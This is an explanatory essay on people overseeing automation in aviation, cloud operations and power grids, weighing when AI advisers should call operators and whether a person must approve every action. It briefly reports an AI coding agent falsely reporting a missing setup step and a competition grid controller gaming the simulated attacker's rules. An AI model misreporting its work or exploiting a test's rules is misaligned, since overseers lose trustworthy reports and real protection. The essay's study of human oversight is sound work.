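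Boeing's tests made that recognition look easier than it was. In a simulator, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. They didn't simulate the faulty sensor, which on the accident flights also shook the captain's control column and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings. The accident crews therefore faced several apparent problems at once, instead of the single problem the test pilots had to identify. Based on the assumed pilot response, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how much protection the design needed.

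The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce, and that aircraft systems show pilots which action matters most. Its report relied on preliminary accident data, and the NTSB stressed that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. Only one of the three crews in the report, the first Lion Air crew, responded well, which is poor support for a design that depended on crews doing so.

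### Opposite orders over Überlingen

A person and a machine can also cause an accident together while both are trying to prevent it. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and coordinates collision avoidance by instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend.

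The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend, just as TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the crew soon obeys |
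| 33 | The copilot points out the TCAS instruction; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They would probably also have missed each other if both crews had ignored it, because the controller had told only the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing would have stayed level.

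The controller didn't know that the Boeing crew had received a TCAS instruction to descend. TCAS didn't automatically send its instructions to the ground, and he missed the crew's radio report because another aircraft was calling on a second frequency. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar screen, and nothing on the screen indicated this. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by telephone.

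The Tupolev crew had poor guidance. Their airline's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found that international rules and the manufacturer's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. In *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, described an earlier incident in which a controller's instruction opposed the TCAS one and advised crews to follow TCAS, but the bulletin came out after the collision.

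The BFU recommended to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that pilots follow a TCAS instruction immediately, whatever the controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It also recommended that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident, ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first.

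Giving TCAS priority makes sense here because the two units coordinate their instructions with each other, and a controller who never receives those instructions can't coordinate with them. Controllers also work from older information than TCAS does. The BFU recommended that radar displays in this airspace update at least every eight seconds, and in eight seconds these aircraft came almost 3 kilometres closer to each other.

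The 737 MAX pilots, by contrast, needed to overrule the automated system, MCAS, because it acted on one faulty sensor and no second machine checked its instructions. A good priority rule therefore applies to a particular function and favors whichever side, human or machine, has better information in the time available. Everyone who can give an order has to know and follow the same rule.

### Amazon's twelve-hour restart

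Many companies' websites and services depend on computers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's automation removed all the internet addresses for its database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region, and other AWS services that relied on DynamoDB began to fail too (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, 2025).

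One program drew up new lists of addresses, and three independent copies of a second program installed them. Before installing a list, each copy checked once that the list was newer than the one in use. That night, one copy was unusually slow. After it had checked its list but before it finished installing it, another copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one. The other copy's routine clean-up deleted the old list, which was now in use. This left no addresses and prevented every copy from installing a replacement.

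The automation had acted on an out-of-date measurement. AWS had three copies of it so that one could fail without stopping the service, but the fault arose from the way two working copies interacted.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes, but they had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could restore the addresses. They finished at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. The outage lasted almost another twelve hours because the systems that depended on the database could not all recover at once.

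The first difficulty was with the software that manages AWS's physical servers. It had to renew its connection with each server, and the requests timed out before it could finish them. Failed requests then went back into the queue and made it longer. If the software can renew r connections per second and a request expires after T seconds, the number of requests it can accept at once is limited:

requests accepted at once ≤ r × T

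If the AWS system could process 200 renewals per second and each request expired after 300 seconds (both figures are invented), it could handle 60,000 requests in time. If 100,000 arrived together, the last would need 500 seconds and would expire first. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the software at 4:14 a.m., and all the connections were back by 5:28.

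The next problem was that a protective system kept removing equipment that worked. AWS regularly tests the equipment that distributes traffic among servers and automatically removes any that fails. New servers were starting before their network connections were ready, so they failed the tests, passed them later and then failed again.

Monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the part of the automation that moved traffic away from whole groups of equipment. The healthy equipment returned to service and the connection errors stopped. Switching it off was safe because the system could keep running with all its equipment in place, although a real failure would have needed more attention from staff in the meantime. Engineers switched the automation back on at 2:09 p.m., soon after the servers recovered.

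AWS also disabled the address automation worldwide, although it had failed in only one region. The company said it would fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect lists before turning the automation back on. It also planned to limit how much capacity the traffic equipment could remove at once, and to test the recovery of the server software regularly. AWS had tested that software at large scale before, but a system that handles heavy load in normal operation can still fail when everything reconnects at once.

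### Designing a stop for a grid controller

Suppose a grid company installs a controller that uses large batteries to regulate voltage. The company first has to decide which command takes priority if the controller tells a battery to absorb reactive power and an operator tells it to produce some. Giving the operator priority is reasonable for slow voltage changes, but the protection relays should keep priority over both. The control room's screen should show whether the controller or an operator has control of each battery, and the priority rule should also cover instructions given by telephone.

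The company then must choose what the batteries do when someone presses stop. Freezing them at their last output is simple, but if the controller has already pushed the voltage too high, this preserves the error, as the cutout did on the Ethiopian flight. Setting every battery's output to zero can be worse, because the voltage will jump if the batteries were absorbing a lot of reactive power. Switching to a fallback controller is usually better, provided it can recover from the state the faulty controller leaves behind. Engineers should therefore test the stop in a simulator after letting the main controller make things worse for a while, since that is when an operator is most likely to use it.

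To see why the automation is going wrong, operators need the controller's recent commands displayed next to the measurements it used. On the 737 MAX, a warning that two sensors disagreed would have pointed to the fault more directly than separate alarms about speed and altitude. But operators shouldn't have to diagnose the fault before they stop the controller. The company can choose a simple trigger, such as three commands in a row that move the voltage away from its target, and authorise the operator on duty to stop the controller without asking anyone.

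The company should name the person who decides whether to restart the controller and the evidence that person needs, including what failed and how engineers know it won't recur. The controller can first run without its commands reaching the batteries, so that engineers can compare them with what the fallback does. It can then take back control of one battery at a time, with limits on how quickly it may change each battery's output. Operators should practise the restart using tools that still work when the controller and its network don't.

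## AI advisers and when they should call the operator

Some AI tools in control rooms only suggest actions, and an operator must approve each one. This approval step seems to make them safer than a controller that acts alone, but the operator has to wait for the advice, read it and judge it within the time available. If the tool fails to detect that a problem is beyond its abilities, the operator may find out only when very little time is left.

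### What control rooms use now

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to deal with lines likely to be overloaded the next day. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version, which covered nine substations in one part of the 110 kV grid. The tool looks for ways to reroute power by changing connections inside substations, which is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output. Operators do this planning the evening before, so they can wait about an hour for an answer. They see a table of possible plans for the day, with the highest line loading and the amount of switching in each, and choose one. Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

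In the first deployment, the tool tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. Calculating new plans every evening would have taken too long, and operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, could not have absorbed a fresh set every day. TenneT revised the shortlist less often, after going through new plans with the operators, so most of the hard thinking about a plan happened weeks before anyone used it.

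The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which oversees grid reliability in much of the western United States, uses AI for a different planning job, managing equipment outages. Every day it receives more than 500 requests to take generating equipment out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* describes a pilot that used language models to help manage such requests. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the tool pointed staff to the few relevant documents out of hundreds and did not make predictions.

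*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's 2026 account of an industry panel, reports that the system is now in live use and does more than before. Each night, AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, analyse the next day's requests in under eight minutes. Another agent monitors critical outages around the clock and raises alerts. Human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built and sells the software, though CAISO presented the figures.

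CAISO staff spend about 40 hours reviewing a day's requests, or roughly three and a half minutes per request, whereas the agents take about one second on each. Someone at the panel asked how to catch a critical event that the AI misses, and part of the answer was that people provide a second line of defence. This works only if reviewers still look carefully at requests the agents didn't flag, but most of the time savings would come from spending less time on those requests.

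Switzerland has gone further by turning an AI adviser into an autopilot. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes the Optimizer, which the grid company Swissgrid developed to predict imbalances between generation and consumption and pick the cheapest reserves to correct them. Operators hardly used it as an adviser, partly because it took up too much of their time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help operate it. In the first five months of 2025, the company changed the Optimizer so that it activates the reserves itself, and operators now check the results regularly.

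Automating this task was reasonable, since a poor choice is usually as easy to correct as one in the Nordic dispatch. But it replaced approval with supervision, because of the burden on operators as well as the quality of the AI's decisions. Steiner, who works for Swissgrid, doesn't say how often the Optimizer makes mistakes or when it calls an operator.

Two American projects are further from live use. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, lets an operator ask for grid studies in ordinary language. One agent, for example, schedules power production, while another simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that could fail. The *GridMind* paper reports that the system gave correct results on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5. Established engineering software does the calculations, which should prevent invented numbers, but a correct calculation can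 still answer the wrong question or use an outdated model of the grid.

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presents the other project, eGridGPT, as a research platform. The platform combines language models with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, to help operators interpret data and make decisions.

| Tool | Timescale | Status | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
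| GridOptions | The evening before; about an hour to compute | Live | The operator chooses a plan |
| CAISO's agents | Overnight, for the next day; one agent monitors continuously | Live | Reviewers decide |
| Swissgrid's Optimizer | Close to real time | Live since 2025 | The AI, with operators checking results |
| GridMind | While the operator waits | Tested on standard grid models | The operator; it only recommends |
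| eGridGPT | Designed for minute-by-minute operation | Research platform in 2024 | The operator; it supports decisions |

The two advisers in live use do most of their work hours before anyone has to act, when a slow answer does little harm. The research tools are meant to work much closer to the event.

### How slow advice uses up the time budget

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define the latest moment at which a decision is still useful:

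last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

In the example of the line that overheats in 600 seconds, calling the power station takes 60 seconds and the station needs another 120 to cut its output. The lead time is therefore 180 seconds, so the operator has 420 seconds to decide.

Suppose an AI adviser receives the first reading after 30 seconds and takes five minutes to analyze it. Its recommendation arrives at 330 seconds, which leaves the operator 90 seconds to notice it, check it and decide. With a median response time of 60 seconds and the same spread as before, the operator would be late 31% of the time. An operator who started at 30 seconds, without waiting for the recommendation, would have 390 seconds. Even if working without advice doubled the median response time to two minutes, the operator would be late only 7% of the time.

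Waiting for advice can therefore make the outcome worse, even if the advice is good. The line keeps heating at the same rate while the operator waits, which leaves much less time to act. The recommendation may also be out of date, because it is based on the state of the grid when the calculation began.

A decision can be urgent even when the event is far away. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an operator who starts work at 7:00 a.m. with two forecast problems. One could occur at 9:00, and three actions could correct it. The other could occur at 8:30, but only one preventive action is available, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it. An adviser that sorts problems by when they will happen would show the 8:30 problem as an hour and a half away.

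Calling the operator immediately isn't always right. For example, the forecast for 9:00 may improve by 8:00, in which case the best choice is to do nothing. An adviser should therefore show the last time to decide next to each option, and remove options once that time has passed. It should also have its own time limit. If it has found nothing useful after a minute, for example, it should report that to the operator then instead of waiting for the full study to end.

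### Raising an alarm before the AI fails

The French grid company RTE has helped run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents operate a simulated grid. In most of these, an agent only tried to keep the grid running. The 2021 competition also tested whether an agent could warn an operator that it was about to fail.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which each agent ran the grid through 24 scenarios, each lasting a simulated week, while an opponent disconnected lines at random times. The agent could raise an alarm at any five-minute step and had to identify which of three areas was in trouble. When the grid failed, an alarm counted only if it had come more than 10 minutes and at most an hour beforehand. The ideal was 35 minutes, which the designers considered enough for an operator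 to study the problem properly.

For a valid alarm, the published results fit this formula:

alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((warning in minutes − 35) / 25)²] × area factor

The area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. The paper's printed formula omits the square, but its reported scores match the formula only if the square is included.

| Outcome | Right area | Wrong area |
|---|---|---|
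| Failure with 35 minutes' warning | 100 | 67 |
| Failure with 20 minutes' warning | 64 | 43 |
| Failure with 15 minutes' warning | 36 | 24 |
| Failure without a valid alarm | −200 | −200 |
| No failure | 100 | 100 |

To discourage constant alarms, the designers gave the operator an "attention budget". Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with less than one point left couldn't raise an alarm. The alarm score made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

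The best agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. Before the other three, its best alarm came only ten minutes ahead of the failure. The second-best agent also failed eight times and gave four valid warnings. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine warnings named the right area, so an operator who relied on the others might have started looking in the wrong place.

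The best agent raised an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 while it kept the grids running, so most of its alarms did not come shortly before a failure. Some may still have been justified, because the agent could have solved the problem itself after raising the alarm. Luck also played a part in two scenarios, where both leading agents gave their last warning at about the right time. Marot and colleagues note that the agents had run out of alarm budget and would probably have raised another alarm if they could.

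No person took part in these simulations, so the alarms never brought in an operator to try to save the grid. The attention budget was an assumption about people rather than a measurement. The competition therefore tested whether AI can predict its own failures, which it must do to call an operator early, but not whether operators can use the warning.

A further experiment suggests that these predictions may get harder as the AI improves. The researchers tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They applied it to two agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulations to choose corrective actions. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one. The active agent could fix the obvious problems, so an overload no longer meant that failure was coming, and its remaining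 failures had more complicated causes.

The researchers then added a check that simulated the loss of each vulnerable line in advance and raised an alarm if the result looked dangerous. This increased the number of valid warnings to 21 for the passive agent and 13 for the active one. Checking in advance matters because a grid can go from safe to failing within minutes of losing a line, so a warning issued after the loss would come too late.

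The competition's 2023 scoring rules still included alerts (RTE, 2023), but the 2026 rules reward only low operating costs and the use of renewable energy. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios on a larger grid, and the scoring did not require it to warn anyone before it failed the other 19. The controller is clearly capable, but the scenarios have changed too much for a fair comparison with 2021.

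The controller would need additional software to alert the operator in time. It compares actions mainly by simulating the next ten minutes, and under the 2021 rules an alarm ten minutes before a failure was too late.

One of the controller's tactics also shows why an operator might need to question an AI's advice. The simulated attacker cancels an attack if a vulnerable line in the same region is already out of service, so the controller keeps one disconnected in each region. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this tactic depends on the competition's rules. On a real grid, a storm can damage lines even when another is already disconnected, so the tactic would leave the operator with fewer lines and no added protection.

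### Choosing when to call

Suppose an AI adviser keeps estimating the chance that the grid will fail unless someone intervenes, and calls the operator when the estimate reaches a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier calls but more false alarms. If the estimates are accurate and the risk changes gradually, the threshold equals the share of calls that would be followed by a failure if nobody acted. At a threshold of 50%, for example, half of the calls would be false alarms.

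False alarms make people less likely to respond to true ones. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton measured this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), an experiment with students busy with another task. Most responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so if 75% were true, they responded to roughly 75%.

The table applies this pattern, with invented warning times, to a grid that would fail 20 times a year without intervention. For operators who respond, the assumed median time to study the problem and act is 15 minutes, with the usual spread (σ = 0.8).

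| Threshold | Warning | Calls per year | Calls the operator responds to | In time, if the operator responds | Failures prevented, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 min | 25 | 80% | 31% | 5 |
| 50% | 30 min | 40 | 50% | 81% | 8 |
| 20% | 60 min | 100 | 20% | 96% | 4 |

The middle threshold is best here. At 80%, the operator takes most calls seriously but usually has too little time to respond. At 20%, the operator has plenty of time but ignores most of the calls.

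The result depends heavily on how operators respond to false alarms. If they responded to every call, the 20% threshold would be by far the best, preventing 19 of the 20 failures. A hundred calls a year is only about two a week, and operators whose job is to prevent blackouts might well investigate all of them. But an adviser that watches 50 possible problems, each with that many false alarms, would create a much heavier workload. A grid company should measure how its own operators respond before it chooses a threshold.

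The adviser can also make each call easier to check. It could show a quiet notice at 20%, with the area and the reason for concern, and sound an alarm only at 50%. An operator with time could then study the problem early, while a busy one could wait. Marot's 2020 paper similarly recommends that an assistant interrupt less often and more briefly when the control room is under pressure.

If an operator responds to a true call and prevents the failure, the log shows a call followed by no failure, just as it does after a false alarm. A company that counts these calls as false alarms will think its adviser is too sensitive and may raise its threshold for calling. Engineers can avoid this mistake by rerunning the event in a simulator without the operator's action.

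### How much to check, and when to give control back

When the AI has been doing the work itself, a handoff requires deciding how closely to check the AI and when it can have control again, as well as calling the operator. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats these two decisions as one problem, because closer checking changes how risky it is to give control back to the AI.

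Their example is a coding agent that tried to open a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later, it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. One error can lead to others, because the agent goes on working with false information. The researchers represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In simplified form:

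incident rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × (sum of the fading effects of past incidents)

Suppose the baseline rate is 0.1 incidents per hour, and each incident raises the rate by 0.5, an increase that halves every hour. Right after two incidents, the rate is 1.1 per hour without checking. A checking effort of 0.8 lowers it to 0.3. After three hours with no further incidents, the rate falls to 0.225 even without checking. A supervisor could therefore check closely at first and give back control later, when the recent errors matter less. The work may look fine again well before then, so its current quality isn't enough to decide when to give back control.

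Yan and colleagues found that past incidents helped predict new ones in two collections of records from AI agents. They chose and labelled some of the data themselves, and describe this analysis as exploratory.

A policy trained in a simulation chose how much to check, when a person should take over and when the AI should resume. It balanced the quality of the work against human time, risk and the number of handoffs. The policy scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout.

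The best division of work depended heavily on the assumptions. When the simulation began with the AI in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time under the standard settings. This fell to 1% when incidents had half as strong an effect on later ones, and rose to 74% when the effect was one and a half times as strong. When handoffs carried a larger penalty, whoever started in control tended to keep it. A company that makes it tedious for operators to take over could therefore leave an AI in charge for longer than anyone intended, because the AI started in control.

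A power grid or a chemical plant would need a different model in several respects:

- The model assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly. In a plant, a faulty sensor may go unnoticed for hours. The researchers suggest that such delays could make continuous supervision more valuable, because incidents can accumulate before anyone takes over.
- The supervisor sets how likely a takeover is per minute, not exactly when it happens. With an average wait of one minute, there is a 14% chance that the AI is still in control after two minutes. Yan and colleagues leave out emergency overrides, which a plant can't do without.
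- Each handoff has a cost, but the person is fully effective at once. An operator who has been out of the loop needs time to work out what is going on.
- A software project can usually wait while someone investigates. An overheating line can't, so the model would need a point of no return.

The link between checking and returning control should still hold in a plant. After an adviser makes one bad recommendation, operators have reason to check the next few more closely, even if the grid has returned to normal.

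### Whether operators notice bad advice

Operators have not always welcomed these tools. When the first version of the Optimizer arrived, Swissgrid's operators pointed out that they had been activating reserves for decades and asked "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" Viebahn and colleagues say that operators who are used to software that finds problems won't necessarily trust software that also suggests solutions. TenneT involved its operators throughout the design of GridOptions, and they asked for side-by-side comparisons of plans and a warning when a plan required someone to operate a switch on site.

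In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis based partly on observations in TenneT's control room, Koster (2025) reports that forecasts often differ from what happens. Operators then have to search several separate systems for a solution with little time left, and they accept a worse one than they could have found earlier. They are likely to want advice most in this situation, when they have the least time to check it.

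*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) argues that GridOptions reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI by showing operators evidence for and against several options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is plausible, but the published results don't test it. Viebahn and colleagues report lower line loadings, Khuhro reports time saved, and Argonne reports that GridMind's answers were accurate. None reports how often people caught a bad recommendation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate human oversight as a recurring gap in research on AI agents, including those for power systems.

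More direct evidence comes from an aviation experiment that long predates current AI. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had no decision aid, another had a display that described the icing, and a third had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display had given instructions.

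Having a trained person in charge was therefore not enough to catch bad advice under time pressure. The study was small, with nine pilots in each group, and grid operators usually have longer to decide and more sources to compare. But its results, like those of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues analysed, support showing an operator the AI's diagnosis, for example that a particular line will overload if another fails, along with the measurements behind it. The operator can then check the diagnosis against the line's readings.

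A grid company that plants bad recommendations in its simulator could also vary how long operators have to respond. If operators catch 80% of the bad recommendations when they have ten minutes but only 30% when they have one, the company knows how much protection it loses when advice arrives late, and can use the same figures to judge whether a veto window is worth the delay. The test should also include some problems for which the AI has no good answer, to see whether it calls the operator early enough for the operator to find one.

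## Whether a person must approve every action

Swissgrid's operators no longer approve each of the Optimizer's choices, and few people would object, because a poor choice of reserves is easy to correct. An AI that could cut off a town is a different matter, and many engineers and regulators want a person to approve what it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Grave actions need a decision by a person who is responsible for them.
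2. Only a decision made at the time of the action counts.
3. A person can make that decision well.
4. Therefore, AI should not act on infrastructure without a person's approval.

The argument's first premise covers only grave actions, so it does not support the conclusion that a person must approve every action. A company could require approval only for grave actions, but someone would have to decide which actions are grave before the AI proposed any. That decision would authorise the minor actions in advance, so even a strict approval rule relies on decisions that people make beforehand.

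### Who answers for a grave action

If an AI controller disconnects 40,000 homes to stop a voltage collapse, its decision in effect determines who bears the harm. Some of those households depend on electric medical equipment, and they can reasonably ask why the company cut them off and not the factory next door. They can't get an answer or compensation from the controller, or hold it accountable. CISA and its partner agencies say that with AI, as with any other tool, "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the safety that depends on equipment working correctly.

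Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operational decisions to AI blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Requiring a person to approve every action seems to fix this, because each action then has a named approver.

But the person named may have had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France 447, which many people remember as simple pilot error.

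In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had some control, since a person watching the road could probably have braked in time. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier that people do this job badly.

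Requiring approval for every action could leave operators blamed for decisions they had no real chance to judge. An operator might accept 400 sound proposals from an AI in a year, then approve one that blacks out a town. The log would show the operator's approval. If the operator had a minute to decide and saw only the AI's own summary, the company would have someone to blame but no human judgement in any useful sense. The operator could also be blamed for approving a good proposal too late.

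This is compatible with the first premise, provided that the person responsible for an action is someone who had the time, information and means to change it. With a fast controller, that is usually the engineer who set its limits or the manager who decided to install it. A company can name those people before the controller goes into service, which is fairer than blaming whoever was on shift after an accident.

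### Deciding at the time or beforehand

The second premise starts from the fact that the person on duty may know things no planner could have known. For example, a hospital's backup generator may be out for repair that day, or a crew may be working on one of the lines. An engineer who agreed years ago to let a controller disconnect up to 5% of customers did not decide to disconnect that hospital that day.

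Under this premise, however, the earlier decision doesn't count at all. Nobody approves a relay's trip or a step of load shedding as it happens, and nobody approved the automatic pull-up that saved the F-16 pilot in Arizona. If only a decision at the time counts, all of these are grave actions without a responsible human decision and should have waited for one. The pilot was unconscious and would have died if the pull-up had waited for approval.

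An exception for emergencies would remove most of the cases that the approval requirement was supposed to cover, because automation takes its gravest actions in emergencies. Waiting for approval also has consequences. If a request goes unanswered while the voltage collapses, millions of people may lose power without anyone having decided that they should.

The people who decide beforehand can also think more carefully, because they can run simulations, ask colleagues and change their minds. A reliability coordinator has four months to review a new remedial action scheme, whereas an operator asked to approve the scheme's action would have less than a tenth of a second.

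A better defence of the premise accepts all this for relays and argues that AI is different. An engineer can read a relay's setting and know what it will do at any current. A learned controller might take in 50 measurements, and even if each could have only ten values, there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations, far too many to test. Engineers have to test a sample. If the controller handles n randomly chosen test cases without failing, they can be 95% confident that

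failure rate < 3 / n (approximately)

If a learned controller handles 10,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 3,300, but only in emergencies like the simulated ones. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an AI system faced with something new may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Someone who authorises a learned controller therefore knows much less about what they are agreeing to than someone who sets a relay.

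Engineers can get back some of that certainty by authorising limits on a learned controller's commands and enforcing them with an action filter or a fallback controller. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that covers this use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. Engineers can inspect these limits much as they inspect a relay setting.

They should then ask what the worst command within the limits would do, because they are authorising that command too. If it would waste some money, they can reasonably let the controller act alone, but if it would disconnect a hospital, the limits are too wide.

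Limits don't remove the objection entirely, since they can be based on the wrong measurement, as they were in the Iberian load-shedding relays. But fixed settings can surprise people too. Anyone could have read the settings of the power supplies in Virginia's data centres, yet no planning study predicted that so many sites would drop out together. A learned controller is harder to predict than a relay, but only in degree.

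Even where the objection succeeds, a person still can't approve every action in a fast loop. If engineers can't confine a learned controller well enough for such a loop, they should use a conventional one. In a loop that takes minutes or hours, having a person approve each action is a real alternative.

### Tracking and tracing

If the timing of a decision doesn't settle whether people are in control, another test is needed. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where almost everyone supported the idea but few could define it.

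The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The relay that tripped for heavy load in Ohio in 2003 failed this condition, because its engineers wanted it to trip for short circuits.

The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for the results. Neither condition requires that person to be present when the system acts.

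| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Relay with a recently reviewed setting | Good for the faults that engineers studied | Good, because the engineers know what it does |
| Relay that nobody has reviewed for fifteen years | Doubtful, because the grid has changed | Weak, because nobody now understands its effects |
| Learned controller inside tested limits | As good as the tests and the limits | Good, if a named engineer understands both |
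| AI whose operator approves everything within seconds | Depends on the AI alone | Weak in the control room, because the operator doesn't understand the actions |

In the last two rows, the controller that acts alone may be under more meaningful control than the AI that waits for permission, which is the opposite of how an approval rule would rank them.

The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons should count when a grid company's conflict with a hospital's. The tracing condition requires only one person, so a company could name an engineer who had no power to delay the project. That engineer, rather than the control room operator, would then take the blame for a failure. Checking a controller against these conditions is still better than counting how many of its actions someone approved.

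### Whether the person can judge

The third premise is easiest to defend where operators have time and their own sources of information. TenneT's operators, who choose a switching plan the evening before, have both. According to CISA, involving operators also provides context, helps detect the AI's errors, and keeps operators in practice for emergencies, which would be useful even if the AI never made a mistake.

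The premise is much weaker under time pressure, as the pilots with the faulty icing display showed. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea", and that people don't always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because they can't always see how it reached them.

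In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and similarly argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Many government algorithms assess individuals, for example for bail or benefits, so this evidence applies only loosely to control rooms.

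Green's remedy is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that any human oversight works, and the public could review the proposal. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as a response to automation bias. For infrastructure, this approach would put most of the human effort into advance authorisation and require a company to prove that an approval step works before relying on it.

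Better AI makes the approver's job harder in one respect. If a fraction p of proposals are wrong, and the operator refuses a fraction c of the wrong ones and v of the right ones, then

share of refusals that are correct = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × v)

An operator might refuse 80% of wrong proposals and 1% of right ones. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, 62% of the refusals are correct. If the AI improves until only one proposal in a thousand is wrong, only about 7% of the refusals are correct, and the operator blocks more than twelve good actions for each bad one. As with a veto window, requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a bad action does far more harm than blocking a good one.

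The third premise is therefore true of some decisions and false of others. The whole argument supports requiring approval only for grave actions, when there is time for it and the operator can check the proposal independently. Thapa and colleagues give approval a similarly limited role. Their "bounded deployment" restricts the AI through approval gates, narrow permissions, isolation from other systems and a way to undo what it has done.

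### American and allied guidance

Official texts can seem stricter about approval than they are. The joint guidance that CISA and its partners first issued on 3 December 2025 advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. The guidance is voluntary and does not forbid such control.

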